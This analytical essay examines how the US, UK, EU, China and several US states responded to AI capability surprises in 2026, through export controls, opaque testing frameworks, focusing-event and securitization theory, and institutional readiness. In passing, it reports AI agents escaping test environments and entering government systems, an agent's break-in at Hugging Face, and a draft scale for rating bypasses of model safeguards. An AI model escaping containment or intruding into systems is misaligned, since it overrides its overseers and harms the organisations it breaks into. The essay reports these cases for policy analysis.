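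Trump's tone softened in the autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). In a speech on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

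The statements and the actions conflict less than they first appear to. The "hoax" remark was about human extinction, while the agencies were mostly worried about hacking and codebreaking. Trump also objected to regulation in general, whereas officials mostly dealt with companies one at a time. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, saw the June order as an attempt to combine opposition to regulation with acceptance that the government could not ignore serious security risks.

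Companies cannot easily use statements like these to predict what officials will do. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House says AI should not be regulated but shapes the industry through individual decisions. The actions are also weak evidence that Trump changed his mind, because the NSA's director or the commerce secretary can respond to a dangerous model even if the president's general view of AI stays the same.

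### The dispute over unofficial licensing

Critics argue that these individual decisions amount to a licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Adam Conner says the administration now decides what standards powerful models must meet, who can use them early and when the public gets them. Congress never passed a law for this purpose. The administration reportedly finished the framework for covered models in early August but refused to publish it. In October 2026, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

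This criticism does not come only from Trump's political opponents. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was really compulsory approval, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks that PYMNTS quotes from Politico. He blamed a lack of preparation, arguing that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed.

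Khan's point suggests that surprise may have kept officials from preparing. If they had expected a model like Mythos Preview, they could have written rules and hired testers in advance. Instead, the June order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework, and officials restricted three models before the 60 days were up.

A licence is normally a permission that the law requires, and only the June export controls clearly fit that definition. OpenAI could legally have refused to limit GPT-5.6. The argument for calling the whole arrangement licensing depends on what happens to companies that refuse. The best example is Anthropic, which reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable and then received a binding order. But Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration, so its case cannot show how officials would treat a company they liked.

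One of Conner's main worries is that, without published rules, officials could treat political parties or companies unequally. He argues that they could let one party use a new model before an election and deny it to the other, or delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president had invested. He does not say that either has happened.

The case for the government's approach rests on speed and secrecy. Anthropic's models had been available for three days when Lutnick sent his letter, and Congress could not have passed a law in that time. Publishing the details of a hacking test could help developers tune their models to pass it, and publishing the results could help attackers choose a model. VandeHei calls the handling of the encryption findings "smart, proactive thinking". OpenAI had opposed making the GPT-5.6 process permanent, but Altman thinks encryption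 is a special case because the government has a strong interest in it.

Conner accepts part of this argument, saying that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government must disclose the decision, courts can review it and Congress can override it. Officials could then act within hours and explain themselves later. The need for speed justifies these emergency powers, but not leaving a company without a way to appeal.

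It is also easier to defend secrecy about what a test contains than about the rules of the process, such as how long a review may last or what a company can do if it disagrees. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, provided that the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

After the June dispute, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a public scale for judging ways around a model's safeguards. The scale rates each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. The scale would have given Lutnick and Amodei specific criteria to argue about. However, the companies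 drafting it sell or distribute the models it would cover, so the government would need its own testers to check their scores.

Several senators wrote to the Trump administration asking for information about its AI testing framework. In early November the administration was still refusing to release any, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

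## Whether surprises change governments lastingly

Most of the US measures of 2026 were executive orders, requests or voluntary promises, which a later president could drop as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's AI order. Whether the surprises have a longer effect depends on why governments acted and what they set up while AI had their attention. Two theories from political science are relevant. Thomas Birkland's work on focusing events deals with sudden shocks that briefly make new policy possible. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver's theory of securitization describes how officials get others to accept an issue as a matter of security.

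### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, and Birkland later defined it more precisely. Under Birkland's definition, as given in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it causes harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

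In Kingdon's account, an event draws attention to a problem, but policy changes only if somebody also has a workable proposal ready and the politics are favourable. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts elections, interest groups and the public mood as part of politics. When problem, proposal and politics come together, the opportunity for change is short. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later. School shootings attract at least as much attention but seldom change American law, partly because each side floods the debate with its own explanation.

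Birkland has become more cautious about the theory. His *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) argues that an event does not guarantee change, though it can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend. DeLeo and colleagues argue that single events seldom lead to new policy, which more often follows repeated experience of the same problem. They also warn that a new law does not prove that a government has learned anything, since many laws just give existing programmes more money.

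By this definition, most of the capability surprises of 2026 were not focusing events. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis harms nobody, and although the encryption weaknesses could do harm, officials and companies had reportedly discussed codebreaking in private for months before the public knew. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the definition far better, because it was sudden and had a named victim. But the strictest American measure, the export controls on Anthropic's models, came a month before the break-in.

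The theory can partly explain this. DeLeo and colleagues note that warning signs sometimes accumulate so fast that they affect officials much as a disaster would, as happened with Ebola in 2014. Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed it within weeks may have had that effect in Washington.

### Securitization

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises the securitization theory that Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. An official or other powerful person declares that something valuable, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival. If the relevant audience accepts this, the government can take emergency measures outside the normal rules. If the audience does not, the declaration is only a "securitizing move". Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism, but governments treat only terrorism as a security emergency. The theory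 explains this difference, and it applies to real threats as well as imaginary ones.

It is hard to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim. *'Securitization' revisited* points out that the theory's founders gave only vague criteria for this, and that there may be several audiences. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament.

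The American measures of 2026 fit the original theory badly. Trump called fears of extinction a hoax while his officials were restricting models, and the officials used existing export law, so they did not need to persuade Congress. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access to AI from open politics to national security, which, if accurate, means the change cannot have depended on persuading the public.

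Later versions of the theory, such as the one in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), also count cases in which officials treat an issue as a threat, whatever they say about it. This broader definition describes the American measures well, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any security measure then counts as confirmation.

A study of 25 texts by US government bodies, technical experts and news media found that the language used about AI varied with who was speaking. Some texts name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional action, while others describe a risk and propose precautions and regulation. In a 2019 report by a national security commission, militarization made up 10.7% of the coded passages and regulation 3.3%. In Biden's 2023 order, the figures were 1.6% and 20.3%. The sample is small, and all the texts predate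 the surprises of 2026. Still, if institutions shape how officials describe AI, Trump's choice of an intelligence chief to lead AI policy may have more lasting effects than any single restriction.

### Britain

Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, long before the surprises. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow. Its dependence on companies is awkward because politicians may soon want it to act as a regulator.

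On 12 October, the British government said it would expand the work of two pilot projects that had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Officials also began planning for serious incidents involving AI agents and considering how companies should report near misses. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

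Days later the government proposed a much stronger power. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Britain would have trouble enforcing this against a company with no British staff or customers, but the largest developers have both.

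Incidents seem to have influenced Parliament more than test scores did. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to examine models and stop dangerous ones. The committee's MPs, from three parties, wrote that recent incidents had damaged public trust, and mentioned agents that had escaped test environments and got into government systems.

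The NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, responded directly to a test result. On 1 December, after two OpenAI models completed AISI's hardest simulated attack, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet. On 3 December, the NCSC confirmed the encryption discovery behind the American warning.

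The NCSC could confirm the discovery within a day because it had technical staff and a trusted channel to American intelligence. Neither resulted from the 2026 surprises, and Muller (2025) observed in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* that AI and cybersecurity were already merging in British policy by February 2025. Britain therefore illustrates Birkland's later view that events speed up existing trends. The case also shows how much a government may depend on an ally.

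### The European Union, China and three American states

The European Union delayed part of its AI Act during the same months. The Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide whom to hire or who gets a loan. These duties were due to take full effect in August 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, or CFR, an American think tank. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

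This is good evidence that a run of surprises doesn't automatically lead to stricter rules, but it doesn't show that European officials ignored the surprises. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, before the main surprises, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The postponed duties also have little to do with hacking or codebreaking, and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. That harm has identifiable victims, as Birkland's theory would lead one to expect of a problem that gets quick action.

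China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad. Foreigners could still use the models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and already public technology would be exempt.

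Those exceptions suggest that the Chinese draft has aims besides preventing misuse. A foreign criminal could misuse a model through a website without having a copy, so the draft does more to keep valuable technology in China than to keep it from bad users. In June, by contrast, the United States had barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The Chinese draft may still reflect concern about new abilities, but it would also make sense if AI had merely become commercially valuable.

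*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) argues that such differences arise because the three powers use the same AI security terms to mean different things. The EU regulates AI mainly as a danger to people's rights, the United States has relied on guidance that leaves much to industry, and China ties AI to social stability and technological self-reliance. If so, the same surprise will support different policies in each place.

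Three American states chose disclosure and audits. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State | Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York | RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
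| Illinois | SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The surprises of 2026 cannot explain the first two laws. California's law took effect three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, so Mythos may have helped it pass, but the Hugging Face break-in became public too late to have shaped its text.

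All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures. In the podcast episode *Making AI policy*, Grossmann discusses research by Chinnu Parinandi, who found that party control and the capacity of state institutions shape which AI policies states adopt. These factors change slowly, so they may protect state laws from a loss of interest in AI, but they don't protect them from Congress, which has already considered a moratorium on state AI regulation.

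### Rival explanations

Competition with China probably explains much of the American preference for security measures. The 2019 commission report that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed mentioned China 696 times, years before any model could break into a network. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* examined 63 federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020 and found little attention to focusing events, the sudden shocks that draw attention to a problem. American officials evidently didn't need a shock to think of AI strategically. But the rivalry had existed for years, so it alone can't explain why they began testing models for hacking ability in 2026. Competition can also work against security measures, since Trump called off the first signing of the June order to protect America's lead.

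Companies have used the same rivalry to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Google both invoked global competition or national security when the government asked for advice on its AI plan, and argues that this framing turns ordinary policy choices into questions of national survival. Lobbying may help explain why so many American measures were voluntary and why the final June order gave the government less early access than the draft did. It doesn't explain the export controls well, because they forced a company to switch off its best models.

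Elections explain less, since the export controls came nearly five months before the US midterms of 3 November, although Trump's softer remarks about guardrails came around the time of the vote. Britain changed prime minister during 2026, and in Kingdon's theory a change of leader is an obvious opportunity for new policy. Andy Burnham's AI taskforce may therefore be as much a result of the new government as of any AI model.

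Most Americans already wanted more AI regulation before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* cites a poll from that March in which 74% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Such one-sided opinion can make a measure safer for politicians, but it does not explain why they acted in June or why they chose secret tests over the ordinary regulation people had asked for.

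Of the rival explanations, incidents are the hardest to separate from capabilities, because an agent can break into a company only if it is able to. The distinction still affects policy. A government worried about capabilities will want to test models before release, while one worried about incidents will want reports of near misses and a plan for stopping agents. The US order in June provided for testing before release. Britain, which had already been testing models for years, did more about reporting and stopping agents in its October measures.

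Timing alone cannot settle any of this. Suppose that ten striking AI results occur at random during a year, and that a government announces its measures on dates unrelated to them. The chance that a given measure comes within 30 days after at least one of the results is

1 − (1 − 30/365)^10 ≈ 58%

More than half of the government's measures would seem to be responses to AI progress even if none of them were. In a year as crowded as 2026, it is more informative to check that officials had not already planned a measure and that its content matches the ability that supposedly caused it. The June order's hacking test passes both checks fairly well. The EU's delay fails the first because it was proposed before the surprises.

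### What foreign policy experts expect

CFR surveyed foreign policy experts about AI between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. In its 30 July summary, CFR reported that only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. The questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how well institutions in different countries will have kept pace by 2035, so the figure is a forecast and does not measure how governments were doing in 2026.

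More than 80% of respondents expected international AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, but over 70% thought that a serious AI accident would make it more coherent. Only 9% thought that an accident would have little effect. CFR's summary calls such an accident "the most likely trigger for change", but this overstates the result, because respondents rated several possible events separately and a binding treaty also scored above 70%.

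The experts were more confident than Birkland now is that disaster leads to reform. They may have been thinking of something much worse than the Hugging Face break-in, which happened after the survey closed. The survey mainly shows what the American foreign policy establishment believes. CFR recruited its own members and those of partner institutes, 84% of those who gave a location were based in North America, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. About 73% considered themselves familiar with international relations, compared with 39% for technical developments in AI.

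### What makes readiness last

To be ready for the next surprise, a government needs people who can test models, and it cannot hire them in the few weeks that an event stays in the news. Britain recruited them early, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI attracted top technical staff despite paying less than companies. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, wrote in September that frontier AI was exposing the limits of testing in the United States.

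Expert staff are of limited use without access to models. AISI's experts can examine a model only if its developer agrees, and a company is most likely to refuse when it expects bad results. Officials who lack a suitable law may also use one designed for something else. In June, the US Commerce Department had export controls available, so it responded to a worry about one model's safeguards by banning foreign users. A power designed for the purpose could have let officials suspend one feature or give the company a week to fix it.

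Published thresholds let companies know in advance when those powers apply, and they make it harder for new officials to change the rules unnoticed. New York's law covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anyone can check that figure, but it measures a company's size rather than the danger of its models, so a small company with a dangerous model could escape the law. The American test for "covered frontier models" measures something closer to danger, but it is classified. A government could publish the level of ability that triggers a review and keep the test questions secret.

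Plans made before an event help because attention fades quickly afterwards. If officials need a year to write a proposal and the public loses interest after three months, they will finish nine months too late. The British work on agent incidents and near misses could therefore be valuable even if nothing serious happens soon. Officials also need to rehearse and fund a plan, or they may forget it before they need it.

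Laws usually outlast orders, but the European delay shows that legislators can weaken a law before its main duties begin. Birkland looked for the effects of an event over the following two years. By that standard, nobody can judge the response to Mythos Preview until April 2028. By then Illinois should have begun requiring audits, the first delayed European duties should apply, and Britain will have had time to pass or abandon its new inspection powers.

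### The costs of security treatment and its defenders' answers

Secrecy is the most immediate drawback, because independent researchers cannot find the mistakes in a classified threshold or test result. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recall Wæver's warning that states may use security claims to expand their power without good reason. Davutoğlu, in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, worries about "unexamined securitisation" and suggests instead a framework that combines strategic needs with democratic accountability.

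Treating AI as a security matter can also worsen rivalry between countries. If one country restricts a model to protect itself, another may think it is preparing an attack and respond in kind, which leaves both less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe an extreme version in which a country bombs a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. More than half of CFR's respondents thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment AI governance, yet they also saw an agreement between those two countries as the most likely route to binding international rules.

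Defenders answer that the danger is real and that ordinary regulation is too slow. Three weeks before the June order, Mahmood (2026) wrote in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that AI product releases "are now national security events". Writers for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argue that only governments can work out what the most dangerous enemies could do with frontier AI, and they want international cooperation alongside a national security programme. Some scholars of securitization make a similar case about climate change, because they think treating it as an emergency might finally mobilise enough resources.

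Measures a country takes for selfish reasons can also protect everyone else. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, which also keeps the models from terrorists. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly to stop such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and an international ban followed. Whether other countries benefit depends on what officials are trying to prevent. Efforts to stop model theft or engineered viruses help other countries, but a race to build the most powerful military AI mostly threatens them.

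The defence is much more convincing for codebreaking methods than for safety reports, audits and incident reporting. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug companies and airlines already face comparable duties under ordinary law, and California, New York and Illinois have imposed such duties on AI developers without declaring an emergency.
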